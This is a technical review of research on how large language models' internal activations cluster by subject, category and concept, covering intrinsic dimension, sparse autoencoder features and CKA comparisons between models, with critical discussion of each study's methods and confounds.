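In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) applied density-peak clustering to models' activations on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They kept up to 200 questions per subject, 9,181 in total, and recorded the activation of each prompt's last token, where the model is about to choose A, B, C or D. They did this for six models, with zero, one, two or five solved examples before each question. They also fine-tuned each model on 1,065 or 1,439 other MMLU questions and then tested it without examples.

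Without examples, the clusters matched the subjects poorly, with an ARI below 0.27. With five examples, Llama 3 8B reached an ARI of 0.82 at layer 4 of 32, where 75 of the 77 clusters had more than 80% of their points from a single subject. Llama 3 70B reached 0.72, with 53 of 69 clusters this pure, and Mistral 7B reached 0.63, with 43 of 53. The paper's appendix lists lower peaks for these last two models, with no explanation for the difference. The table uses the appendix figures because they cover all six models.

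| Model | Highest ARI with subject, five examples | Clusters | Correct answers, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.76 | 60 | 46.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.64 | 59 | 55.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 57 | 63.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.82 | 77 | 66.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.80 | 56 | 69.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.65 | 69 | 79.2% |

A model can evidently sort questions by subject without being good at answering them. Llama 2 7B got fewer than half the answers right, but its clusters matched the subjects better than those of Llama 3 70B. In Llama 3 8B, five examples more than tripled the ARI but raised accuracy only from 63.7% to 66.5%.

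Doimo and colleagues see a link between ARI and accuracy when there are no examples. They report an ARI of about 0.25 for the two Llama 3 models and below 0.18 for all the others, which they describe as less accurate. However, one of the others, Llama 2 70B, answered about 66% of the questions correctly, more than Llama 3 8B.

More examples also moved the best match to an earlier and narrower range of layers. In Llama 3 8B, without examples, the ARI stayed near its modest maximum until about layer 13. With one or two examples it peaked between layers 3 and 9, and with five it had a single peak around layer 3 or 4. A second collection of about 6,700 questions, covering ten mostly scientific subjects and a reading test, gave similar results for the same model. The ARI was above 0.8 when the prompts contained examples.

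These peaks come well before the dimension peak, which is near layer 16 in this experiment. Cheng and colleagues found that tests of grammar and meaning reach their best accuracy only once the dimension is high. Subject matter seems to become available earlier, perhaps because a few characteristic words are often enough to identify it.

### Which subjects lie close together

In density-peak clustering, the density at the saddle between two clusters also measures their similarity. Doimo and colleagues merge the two clusters with the densest saddle between them and repeat until one cluster remains. A tree diagram, or dendrogram, records the order of the mergers.

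Suppose the logarithm of the saddle density is 5 between clusters A and B, 3 between A and C, and 1 between B and C. The method uses no human judgement about the subjects. It merges A and B first, then averages their two values for C, so the combined cluster joins C at a level of 2.

With five examples, the tree for Llama 3 8B had four main groups of related subjects: medicine and biology; philosophy, jurisprudence and moral disputes; mathematics, physics and chemistry; and machine learning and computer science. Similar groups appeared in the other models.

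Without examples, subjects from the same broad field were still near one another, but many shared a cluster. One cluster in Llama 3 8B contained 26 subjects. The fine-tuned version, also without examples, had a cluster of 19.

The trees are good evidence that the arrangement of the clusters is not arbitrary, although Doimo and colleagues did not score the trees against an independent classification of the subjects. Some of the groupings are also odd. In Mistral 7B, virology shared a cluster with computer security, and conceptual physics with medical genetics.

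### Examples shared within a subject

The high ARI with five examples could come from the examples themselves rather than the final questions. MMLU sets aside only five example questions per subject, and Doimo and colleagues drew their examples from this set. Every five-example prompt in a subject therefore contains the same five solved questions, though perhaps in a different order, and shares none of them with prompts from other subjects. Activations that reflected only the examples would still form one cluster per subject.

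The prompts with fewer examples partly test whether shared examples explain the clusters. When each prompt has one example, drawn at random from five, two questions in the same subject share it 20% of the time. With two examples, they share at least one 70% of the time. If the clusters grouped prompts with identical examples, the one-example prompts would form up to five clusters per subject, or 285 in total, and the ARI would be about 0.33. But in Llama 3 8B, prompts with examples formed roughly 60 to 70 clusters through most of the first half of the model, however many examples they contained. This is evidence that the clusters don't just group identical examples, although the method may instead have merged clusters that small.

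A weaker version of this explanation is harder to rule out. Even when two chemistry prompts have different examples, both sets contain words such as "acid" and "electron". A chemistry question that barely mentions chemistry would then land in the chemistry cluster because of the examples before it. The early peak fits this explanation, since attention could carry the prompt's general topic to the last token within a few layers.

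Shared examples can't fully explain the clusters. High-school chemistry and college chemistry have separate sets of examples, but some of their questions fell into the same cluster. The rough grouping by field also appeared in prompts without examples. In the emotion experiment of Kirsanov and colleagues, solved examples made the emotion clouds easier to separate even though they were chosen without regard to the tested sentence's emotion and so didn't reveal it.

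Two experiments would help settle the matter. One would put examples from another subject before each question, such as five law examples before a chemistry question, and check whether the activation joins the law cluster or the chemistry cluster. The other would give every question its own examples, so that no two prompts shared any. Doimo and colleagues ran neither experiment. They compared different numbers of examples and included fine-tuned models, but the examples in a prompt always matched the question's subject. The ARI of 0.82 therefore describes how well the model groups whole prompts. The much lower scores without examples better reflect how well it groups the questions themselves.

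### From subjects to answer letters

Around the middle of the models, the clusters stop following the subject. The change in Llama 3 8B is abrupt:

| Llama 3 8B | No examples | Five examples | Fine-tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest intrinsic dimension, near layer 16 | 14 | 16.5 | 21 |
| Clusters before layer 16 | Under 40 | About 60–70 | Under 40 |
| Clusters after layer 16 | 10–20 | 10–20 | 10–20 |
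| Share of points clearly inside a cluster, before layer 17 | About 0.2 | About 0.6 | About 0.2 |

The dimension starts at about 2.5 after the first round of attention, climbs to its maximum near layer 16 and drops sharply over the next three layers. This drop may account for some of the fall in the number of clusters, since peaks merge more readily when the dimension is lower. But it can't be the main reason, because the dimension is also below its maximum at layer 4, where the five-example prompts form 77 clusters. In Llama 2 7B, the clusters change in the same way even though the dimension doesn't rise and then fall.

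In the second half of the fine-tuned models' layers, four or five large clusters appeared, most of them dominated by one answer letter. These clusters contained more than 70% of the questions in Llama 3 8B between layers 20 and 30, and more than 90% in Llama 3 70B between layers 45 and 75. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) between clusters and letters was about 0.25 in Llama 3 8B, 0.45 in Llama 3 70B and 0.2 in Mistral 7B.

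These scores look low, but a model that gets many answers wrong can't have clusters that match the correct letters well. Suppose that a model answers a share p of the questions correctly, that its mistakes fall evenly on the other three letters, and that its clusters follow its own choices perfectly. If all four letters are equally common, the ARI between its clusters and the correct letters is ((4p − 1)/3)². The fine-tuned models came close to this ceiling:

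| Fine-tuned model | Correct answers | ARI with letters | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 62% | About 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65% | About 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.5% | About 0.45 | 0.51 |

One caption in the paper's appendix describes the letters as the model's predictions. If they were, the ceiling would be 1 and the clusters would match the letters much less closely. The close agreement in the table suggests that the scores refer to the correct letters.

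With five examples, Llama 3 8B was about as accurate as after fine-tuning (66.5% against 65.6%), but the ARI between its clusters and the answer letters stayed below 0.05, and one cluster held 70% of the points. A model can therefore choose well without a separate cluster for each answer. Doimo and colleagues explain that an activation only has to fall on the correct side of the boundary between two letters. If many activations lie near the boundary, they form one continuous mass that a flat boundary can still divide. As the model becomes more confident, the activations move away from the boundary and leave a gap that the clustering method can detect.

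Llama 3 70B fits this explanation. Even without fine-tuning, it formed five large clusters containing about 80% of the questions when its prompts included examples. In four of the five, more than 90% of the questions had the same answer letter. The ARI between the clusters and the answer letters was between 0.35 and 0.40, close to that of the fine-tuned version.

Fine-tuning changed the later layers more than the earlier ones. Doimo and colleagues measured the share of each question's nearest neighbours that stayed the same after fine-tuning. In Llama 3 8B, this share fell from about 0.5 at layer 13 to 0.3 at layer 17. The model was fine-tuned to output a letter, so it is unsurprising that the layers nearest the output changed most.

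### Everyday categories and typical members

Exam subjects are institutional categories whose vocabulary is common in a model's training text. Psychologists have long studied simpler categories, such as birds, fruit and furniture. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised three classic sets of human judgements about such categories, two by Eleanor Rosch and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg. The sets contain 48, 552 and 449 words and cover 34 categories in total. People had rated how typical each word is of its category. For example, an orange is a more typical fruit than a squash.

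Shani and colleagues tested more than 40 models, most with 300 million to 72 billion parameters. They placed each word in the sentence "This is a ___" and averaged the activations of the word's tokens, so each word became one point per layer. They also tested the static embeddings, the vectors a model looks up before its first layer.

They clustered the points with k-means, which divides them into a preset number of groups so as to keep each point close to its group's average. They used as many groups as there were human categories. They compared the two groupings using adjusted mutual information (AMI), which measures how much knowing an item's group in one reduces uncertainty about its group in the other. Like ARI, it is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings.

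The average AMI was about 0.45 for the static embeddings and 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, which matched or exceeded the scores of models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, which predate transformers and give each word a single fixed vector, scored about as well as many modern models at their best layers. Sorting nouns into broad categories therefore seems to require little more than information about which words tend to occur near one another.

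The exact scores are less certain. A table in the appendix gives much lower AMIs for static embeddings, between 0.16 and 0.27 for BERT-large and near zero for several Llama and Qwen models. It also lists negative values of normalised mutual information, which can't be negative. The appendix therefore doesn't support the average of 0.45, or the claim that every model does better than chance before its first layer. The scores at the best layer may be sound, but choosing the best of many layers raises them slightly.

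Shani and colleagues then asked whether the models represent which members are typical. They measured how closely the vector for a word such as "robin" points in the same direction as the vector for "bird", and compared the ranking with people's ratings. (The captions of the result tables describe a comparison with the centre of the cluster instead, which is not the same thing.) The rank correlations were weak in most models:

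| Model | Static embeddings | Layer with the highest AMI |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.44, 0.35, 0.44 | Same vectors |
| BERT-large | 0.38, 0.28, 0.25 | −0.12, 0.15, 0.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.15, 0.16, 0.16 | −0.11, 0.02, 0.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.28, 0.14, 0.20 | 0.05, 0.11, 0.10 |
| Phi-2 | −0.06, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.33, 0.14, −0.03 |

The three numbers in each cell are for Rosch's 1973 data, her 1975 data, and McCloskey and Glucksberg's data.

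Shani and colleagues conclude that the layers that best separate categories are poor at preserving the categories' inner structure. BERT-large and Llama 3 70B fit this description, but Phi-2 mostly shows the reverse. The paper's tables allow 90 comparisons between the two kinds of vector, from 30 models and three datasets. The correlation with typicality was lower at the layer with the highest AMI in 54 comparisons and higher in 33. This is a modest tendency, and because the comparisons cover only two places in each model, they can't establish that the best-separating layer is the worst one for typicality.

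Such a trade-off would make sense geometrically, because a layer that pulled all birds towards a common centre would make the bird cluster more distinct but shrink the differences between a robin and a penguin. Even with weak correlations with cosine similarity, a model could still contain information about typicality that a trained probe might find.

The paper's broader claim is that language models compress their categories more aggressively than people do. Its measure adds two costs:

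L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance of items from their group's centre)

The first term measures, in bits, how much knowing an item's group narrows down which item it is. For 552 words in ten equal groups, it is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The second term is the spread within groups, and Shani and colleagues set its weight β to 1. In every model, the sum of the two terms was lower for the k-means groups than for the human categories.

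However, the second term, the spread within groups, is exactly what k-means tries to minimise, and it is measured using the model's own activations. For a given number of groups, a human grouping can at best equal the smallest possible spread. Human categories would probably still do worse than k-means on activations from a model whose categories were just like ours, unless those categories happened to form the tightest possible groups. The result shows that human categories are not the most compact way to divide these points, but it does not show that people and models follow different strategies.

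### Groups among learned features

Researchers can also cluster directions in activation space instead of points. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. One feature might have a positive weight mainly in text about chemistry and zero elsewhere. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, a dictionary eight times as large has 32,768 features, of which perhaps 64 have nonzero weights for any one token.

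*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) grouped features once by which ones tend to be active in the same stretches of text and once by which ones point in similar directions. At a coarse scale, the two groupings agreed far more than they would if the directions were random. For instance, features for mathematics and computer code occupied a region of their own, which the paper calls a lobe by analogy with the brain. Learned features therefore cluster by broad topic, as the activations of exam questions do.

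The same approach is less reliable for a single concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* asks what happens when a dictionary of straight directions has to represent a curve, such as the ring of weekdays. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues describe three outcomes:

- **Capture.** A small, fixed group of features is active for every day, and their weights work like coordinates that locate the day on the ring.
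- **Shattering.** Each feature covers one part of the ring, so that one is active for Monday and another for Tuesday, with little overlap.
- **Dilution.** Many features with overlapping ranges are active, and no small group of them accounts for the whole ring.

Formally, a dictionary captures a manifold if a single group of features can reconstruct every point on it to within a chosen error, and the group has no more features than the flat space containing the manifold has dimensions. A ring lying in a plane, for example, allows at most two features. The researchers prove that capture is possible when the dictionary includes features that span the flat space, the reconstruction is accurate, and no two features point in similar directions. The last condition requires the cosine similarity between any two features to stay below 1/(2k − 1), where k is the dimension of the flat space, so the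 limit falls from 0.33 for k = 2 to 0.05 for k = 10. The proof also assumes an ideal way of choosing the weights, which a trained autoencoder may not achieve.

Bhalla and colleagues tested an autoencoder on artificial data whose structure they knew. They placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space and added points from several shapes together. The autoencoder had 512 features and captured the shapes best when about four could be active at once. With fewer, it broke the shapes into pieces, and with many more, it diluted them.

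They then trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. For each concept manifold, they added features one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The reconstruction kept improving long after the number of features had passed the number of dimensions the manifold needed, which is the sign of dilution. For example, no single feature represented the calendar year. Some features followed the last digit and became active every ten years, while others followed the decade.

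This makes it harder to treat features as a list of a model's categories. A feature for Tuesday could equally be one section of a ring, even if it looks like a category when a researcher inspects it alone. The better description depends on whether the ring is continuous. Gupta and colleagues found little between neighbouring weekdays after removing the effect of the surrounding text, so one feature per day may be a fair account of weekdays. Temperature and age can take many values in between, so dividing the line among separate features hides more of the structure.

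### Putting the pieces back together

To recover a manifold from scattered features, Bhalla and colleagues record only whether each feature is active (+1) or inactive (−1) and fit an Ising model, a tool that physicists developed for magnets. It gives each pattern s of active and inactive features a probability proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Each hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. Each coupling Jᵢⱼ describes the direct link between features i and j after allowing for all the others. Suppose features for snow and skiing are each often active with a feature for winter. Counting joint activations would link snow to skiing, but their coupling would be close to zero if winter fully explained the connection.

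Features that jointly capture a manifold are active together and have positive couplings. Features that shatter it have strongly negative couplings because they exclude one another, as a token that means Monday doesn't mean Tuesday. Dilution produces a mixture of positive and negative couplings. The method therefore groups features with strong couplings of either sign, whereas ordinary clustering by similarity would place mutually exclusive features far apart.

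Bhalla and colleagues compared this with four other measures on nine features, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature. The couplings, and the probability that one feature is active given that another is, separated the three concepts most clearly, while the cosine similarity between feature directions did not. This is compatible with the work of Li and colleagues, since features for a broad topic can point in roughly the same region even if the angles between them don't distinguish the features of a particular concept. The test was small, and Bhalla and colleagues had already chosen the features for their connection to the three concepts.

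When the researchers applied the method to a whole dictionary, it recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, which tracked how much measurement error or imprecision a scientific text expressed. They call the method a workaround because features that respond to several things at once blur the couplings.

### Counts, distances and surface cues

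The number of clusters depends heavily on the settings. Shani and colleagues fixed it in advance, so their results say nothing about how many categories a model has. In density-peak clustering, the number depends on how strict the threshold for keeping a peak is. Doimo and colleagues varied this threshold, called Z, in Llama 3 8B:

| Threshold Z | Five examples | No examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
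| 0 (keep every peak) | 110 clusters, ARI 0.72 | 70 clusters, ARI 0.28 | 69 clusters, ARI 0.35 |
| 1.6 (default) | 77 clusters, ARI 0.82 | 34 clusters, ARI 0.15 | 34 clusters, ARI 0.23 |
| 4 (strict) | 57 clusters, ARI 0.81 | 13 clusters, ARI 0.02 | 17 clusters, ARI 0.05 |

With five examples, the clusters still match subjects at all three settings, although the number of clusters nearly doubles from the strictest to the loosest. ARI is lower at Z = 0 mostly because single subjects split into several clusters (astronomy forms three), rather than because different subjects mix. The strictest setting gives 57 clusters, which equals the number of subjects only by coincidence, since abstract algebra has two clusters while American and European history share one.

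When clusters are found without labels, the conclusion depends largely on the threshold, Z. At Z = 4, one cluster contains questions from 47 subjects, and a researcher who used only this setting might conclude that the model hardly distinguishes subjects. At Z = 0, many small groups of related subjects appear.

Small categories are also harder to detect. Doimo and colleagues estimated density from each point's 16 nearest neighbours. A subject with only ten questions could not fill such a neighbourhood, so it would be unlikely to form its own density peak, however distinct it was. Their dataset avoids this problem by having at least 100 questions per subject, but ordinary text contains many rare topics. The method also becomes less reliable as the dimension rises. The paper cites earlier work that puts the limit at about 15 to 20 dimensions, and the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B exceeds this where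 its dimension peaks.

Every clustering method also relies on a measure of distance, and different measures can give different groups from the same activations. Doimo and colleagues used straight-line distance on activations taken after a normalisation step, which gives every vector a similar size and then rescales each coordinate by a learned amount. Other studies take the activations before this step, when outlier dimensions can dominate the distances. In either case, a category that a probe can identify may affect the distances too little to form a cluster, so finding no cluster is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the category.

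Questions on the same subject often look alike, so a cluster may reflect their wording. All the moral-scenarios questions in MMLU use the same wording apart from the two scenarios they describe. In Llama 3 8B, given no examples, this subject had its own cluster even at the strictest setting, when most others had merged. The cluster that combined virology with computer security in Mistral 7B may be partly due to the shared word "virus". These cases don't show that clusters reflect only wording, but they make it unsafe to treat a match between clusters and human-defined subjects as a sign of abstraction.

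A simple baseline would cluster the questions by the words they contain, without a language model, and compare the ARI. Rewriting the questions in a common format, or replacing their most characteristic words, would be a stricter test. Mondorf and colleagues did something similar for coloured grids. They compared only puzzles that looked alike, and most of the grouping by operation remained. Doimo and colleagues report no equivalent test for exam questions.

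## Differences between models and over training

Language models differ in size, training data and tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), so a shape found in one model's activations may be missing from another's. Researchers compare models either by a single number, such as the intrinsic dimension at each layer, or by the arrangement of many points, such as which concepts lie close together. Some developers also publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, so researchers can compare stages of training in the same ways.

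### The dimension profile in 28 models

*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* covers 28 open-weight models, including members of the GPT-2, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Gemma families. The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions on grammar, news topics, film reviews, cause and effect, and academic subjects, and estimated the dimension of the representations at the last token of each prompt. The dimension was low in the early layers, higher in the middle and low again at the end. This pattern across layers correlated strongly between models when the researchers compared them by relative depth.

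However, the clearest humps were in the vectors that each layer's small network adds to the residual stream, where the dimension rose and fell sharply. The dimension of the activations in the residual stream itself, which most other studies measure, changed more smoothly and often mainly in one direction. The survey is therefore weaker evidence for a hump in the activations than its summary suggests.

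The hump in dimension appeared only when a model answered well above the baseline. It was sharp on questions about cause and effect but flatter on the science questions in MMLU. Larger models tended to peak earlier and end at a lower dimension, and the Llama and Pythia families had visibly different profiles. Other studies found further exceptions, including a late peak in OPT 6.7B and no rise and fall in Llama 2 7B on exam questions.

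The survey links the dimension profile to the point where a model settles on an answer. To find that point, the researchers applied the output layer to the activation at every depth and checked how often it gave the right answer letter. On MMLU, the sharpest rise in accuracy came just after the peak in dimension. But in the larger Pythia models doing arithmetic, accuracy began to rise after a low point in dimension. The researchers treat the link as a correlation.

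The dimension profile is also a weak indicator of how good a model is. Final-layer dimension was weakly related to accuracy within the Llama family, but not across all the models that beat the baseline.

### Peak dimension and the width of the model

A wider model has more numbers in each activation, so its clouds could spread in more directions. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* compares a small and a larger model from each of three families on passages from Wikipedia:

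| Model | Width | Peak dimension, TwoNN | Peak dimension, maximum likelihood | Final layer, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

The peak dimension rises only slightly with width in every model family, by 2% to 7% when estimated with TwoNN and by 10% to 17% with maximum likelihood. The models are small and old, and the largest has only about twelve times as many parameters as the smallest. The paper acknowledges that the dimension may be higher in much larger models.

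Each estimate also rests on only about 1,800 vectors, taken from every token position in the sampled passages. Neighbour-based estimators underestimate dimension when points are scarce, which would make a wide model with a higher true dimension look more like a narrow one. Some of a point's nearest neighbours may also come from its own passage, so the estimate mixes variation between texts with variation within one text.

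*Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence, with 10,000 sequences per sample and Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The TwoNN dimension stayed in the tens and had no significant relationship with model width. The linear dimension, which is the number of principal components needed to cover 99% of the variance, grew in proportion to width, with a correlation above 0.99, and reached the thousands.

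The two results are compatible because a low-dimensional curved surface can span many linear directions. But the 99% count is very sensitive to directions with little variance. Suppose a cloud of points has one eigenvalue of 90 and a hundred eigenvalues of 0.1. Its participation ratio is about 1.2, but covering 99% of the variance takes 91 components. Part of the growth with width may therefore come from wider models having more of these low-variance directions.

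The peak dimension depends at least as much on the text as on the model. Baroni and colleagues found that it largely followed the length of the input. It was highest for 100-word passages, lower for 18-word sentences and lower still for sentences of about 8 to 13 words. Peaks measured on texts of different lengths are therefore not directly comparable.

### Comparing arrangements with CKA

Two models have no axes in common, and often not even the same number of axes. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids the problem by comparing relations between items. For each model, it subtracts the average activation and multiplies every pair of activations together, which gives a table K of inner products with one row and one column per item. The second model gives a table L of the same size. In its simplest form, the score is

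CKA = (sum of KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ) / √((sum of Kᵢⱼ²) × (sum of Lᵢⱼ²))

Rotating or uniformly stretching either cloud leaves the score unchanged. For example, if one model places three words at −1, 0 and 1 along a line, and another places them in the same order and evenly spaced along a different line, the score is 1. If the second model instead places the words at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the score is 0.71.

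That 0.71 is not evidence of agreement, because all corners of the triangle are alike and swapping the words around would give exactly the same score. Unrelated vectors in high-dimensional spaces cause a similar problem because they all lie at nearly the same distance from one another. Two sets of 100 random vectors with 4,096 numbers each would have a CKA of about 0.98 by this formula, even though neither set contains any information about the other.

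Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, call this the width confounder. They show that the chance level grows roughly with the number of dimensions divided by the number of items. They also identify a depth confounder, which arises because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. The highest score expected by chance rises with the number of layer pairs, and two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs.

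Their remedy is permutation calibration:

1. Calculate the observed score s between the two models.
2. Shuffle the items in one model, so that "dog" in the first is paired with, say, "justice" in the second, and calculate the score again.
3. Repeat this many times and find a threshold γ that only a small share of the scores exceed.
4. Report (s − γ) / (s_max − γ), where s_max is the highest possible score, or zero if s is below γ.

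With an observed score of 0.7, a threshold of 0.2 and a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. In the triangle example, every shuffle gives 0.71, so the threshold is also 0.71 and the calibrated score is zero. If the reported figure is the highest score over many layers, the score for each shuffle must also be the highest over all those layers.

Gröger and colleagues used this calibration to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that models trained on different kinds of data converge on one representation of reality as they grow. After calibration, the apparent convergence in measures of overall arrangement, such as CKA, largely disappeared. Items that were close neighbours in one model still tended to be close neighbours in others, but the distances between them did not match. Much of the earlier evidence that models become more alike as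 they grow may therefore have come from their width and depth.

### How context moves concepts

Hu and colleagues applied permutation calibration, with 200 shuffles per comparison, to 23 base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama, DeepSeek, Mistral, Gemma 2 and Pythia families, ranging from 0.4 to 32 billion parameters. They treated each word's activations across Wikipedia passages as a cloud, and also studied how a word's activation moves when its context changes.

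The experiment compared a neutral prompt, which introduces a word as a concept, with five other framings, which ask for the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes, or general knowledge about it. The word's displacement is its activation in one of these framings minus its activation in the neutral prompt. With about 1,000 words, each framing gives about 1,000 displacements at a given layer.

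The same framing displaced different concepts in different directions. The typical angle between a word's displacement and the average direction was about 38 to 50 degrees, depending on the model and layer. The leading principal component accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation around the average, so the displacements differed from the average in many directions.

But unrelated directions in such a large space would be about 90 degrees from any average. The displacements are 38 to 50 degrees from theirs, so the shared direction still accounts for very roughly half of a displacement's squared length. Each concept moves partly in its own way and partly with the others. Hu and colleagues accept that one vector per context is a useful approximation, but stress that it discards a part of the movement that has its own structure.

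Some of that structure follows the meaning of the words. Hu and colleagues found that abstract words scattered more in direction, and that words with many close neighbours among the Word2Vec word vectors moved a shorter distance, with rank correlations between −0.22 and −0.32. They chose the words so that concreteness and the density of neighbours were almost uncorrelated, so these are two separate effects. Both are modest, since a correlation of −0.3 accounts for about 9% of the variation in ranks. The correlation between concreteness and the distance moved changed sign within Qwen2.5-7B, from −0.09 a quarter of the way through the model to 0.22 at three quarters.

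The arrangement of concepts was similar across models. At matching relative depths, CKA stayed above 0.7 for most pairs of models, though it dropped modestly near the final layers. This held both for how one word's contexts were arranged and for how different words were arranged within the same framing.

To test whether the models agreed only because they had received the same words, Hu and colleagues reassigned words to framings at random. Agreement fell substantially, and the gap between real and scrambled contexts widened with depth. The language models also agreed much less with Word2Vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector, than with each other. The models therefore share more than these simple word vectors contain. They could still have learned all of it from the statistics of text, because Word2Vec and GloVe capture only a small part of those statistics.

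### Predicting one model's displacements from another's

A stricter test of shared structure is whether one model's displacements help to predict another's. Hu and colleagues set aside a fifth of the words and used Qwen2.5-7B as the source model. For each of these held-out words, they measured how similar its displacement in the source was to the displacement of every remaining word. They used those similarities as weights to average the remaining words' displacements in a second, target model:

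predicted displacement of w = Σ sⱼ × (displacement of word j in the target) / Σ |sⱼ|

Here sⱼ is the cosine similarity between the displacements of w and word j in the source model. Suppose that in Qwen, the displacement of "hope" has a similarity of 0.8 to that of "belief" and 0.1 to that of "carpet". If we used only these two words, the predicted displacement of "hope" in Llama would be 0.8 times Llama's displacement of "belief" plus 0.1 times its displacement of "carpet", divided by 0.9. The calculation transfers only the information about which words move alike, without translating Qwen's axes into Llama's.

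The researchers scored the predictions on whether words with a long predicted displacement moved further, and on whether the predicted direction was right after subtracting the average displacement. Without the subtraction, a prediction that every word moves in the average direction would look fairly accurate. In Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, both scores were above zero at all three depths tested. With randomly shuffled weights or random vectors, they stayed near zero.

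This is good evidence that when context moves two concepts in similar ways in one model, it tends to do so in the other. But it doesn't establish that the pattern is specific to language models, because neither baseline took its weights from a sensible alternative source. If similarities from Word2Vec predicted Llama's displacements equally well, the transfer would only show that both models had learned which words are related.

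Across these studies, models are fairly similar in which concepts lie close together and which move alike, but the axes along which this happens are arbitrary. The dimension profile has a similar outline in most models, but the height of its peak, the layer where it peaks and sometimes whether it peaks at all depend on the model and the text.

### Size, capability and training data

Hu and colleagues used CKA to measure how closely other models' displacements matched those of Qwen2.5-32B, the model with the highest MMLU score in their set. Across the 16 other models with published MMLU scores, CKA with Qwen2.5-32B had a correlation of 0.78 with MMLU score. Its correlation with the number of parameters was 0.31, which was not significant (p = 0.24).

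A second measure separated capability and size less clearly. It finds the main patterns in how each model's displacements vary across words, then calculates the angles between the two models' sets of patterns. Agreement by this measure correlated significantly with both MMLU score (0.81) and size (0.67), and the difference between those correlations is small for a sample of only 16 models.

Capability also comes bundled with other properties, as a few of the models illustrate:

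| Model | Parameters | MMLU score | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | 54.8% | About 1.8 trillion tokens |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 66.7% | 15.6 trillion tokens |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3 billion | 70.7% | Pruned and distilled from a 24-billion-parameter model |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 billion | 74.2% | 18 trillion tokens |

The high-scoring models are mostly newer and were trained on more, and probably better, text. Any of these differences could make them resemble Qwen2.5-32B, regardless of how well they answer questions. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate capability from the quality of the training data.

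The models are not independent of one another either. Five of the 16 belong to the reference model's family. The small Ministral models learned from a larger one, so they may have inherited an arrangement that a 3-billion-parameter model would not have developed by itself.

Models also differ in how they tokenise words. A word that is one token in one model may be three in another, in which case Hu and colleagues average the three activations. In studies that use the last token, that token may be a whole word or a fragment, depending on the tokeniser.

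The Pythia family would allow a cleaner test of the effect of model size, because all its models were trained on the same data in the same order. But Hu and colleagues left it out of their comparison with MMLU scores because none have been published for it. Measuring how closely the smaller Pythia models match the largest would show how much size matters when the data are fixed.

### The first thousand steps of training

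Checkpoints of a single model avoid most of these problems because the tokeniser and design stay the same. Lee and colleagues used checkpoints to study when a model's geometry begins to reflect how words combine into meanings. They generated sentences from a template with 50 possible words for each open slot. In each sentence, a person with certain qualities does something to an animal and then to another person.

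In the freest version, every slot varies independently, giving 12 free choices per sentence by the paper's count. In the other versions, the researchers tied two, three or four neighbouring slots together, so that "red" might appear only with "cat" and "blue" only with "dog", for example. This leaves six, four or three free choices but doesn't change how often each word appears. A second set of datasets contained the same sentences with the words shuffled.

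In fully trained models, both the TwoNN dimension and the linear dimension were higher when the sentences had more free choices. Shuffling the words made the TwoNN dimension collapse but the linear dimension rise.

Lee and colleagues measured the surface variety of each dataset by compressing it with gzip, which exploits repeated strings, and recording the file size. In seven of nine models, this size had a rank correlation of 0.86 or more with the linear dimension. The correlation was 0.47 in Pythia-70M and negative, at −0.50, in Pythia-160M. File size had almost no correlation with the nonlinear dimension, estimated with TwoNN, in most models. The researchers conclude that linear dimension reflects the form of the text and nonlinear dimension its meaning.

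That division is too simple, because the TwoNN dimension also rose with the number of free choices, and so with surface variety, for sentences in normal order. Shuffling makes the files larger but lowers the TwoNN dimension, so the two effects can cancel out in the overall correlation. It is safer to conclude that the TwoNN dimension responds to variety mainly when the model can interpret the text.

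The estimate also doesn't equal the number of free choices, since going from three choices to twelve raised it by about 25 rather than nine. One choice among 50 words doesn't have to correspond to one direction, because the words don't lie along a line.

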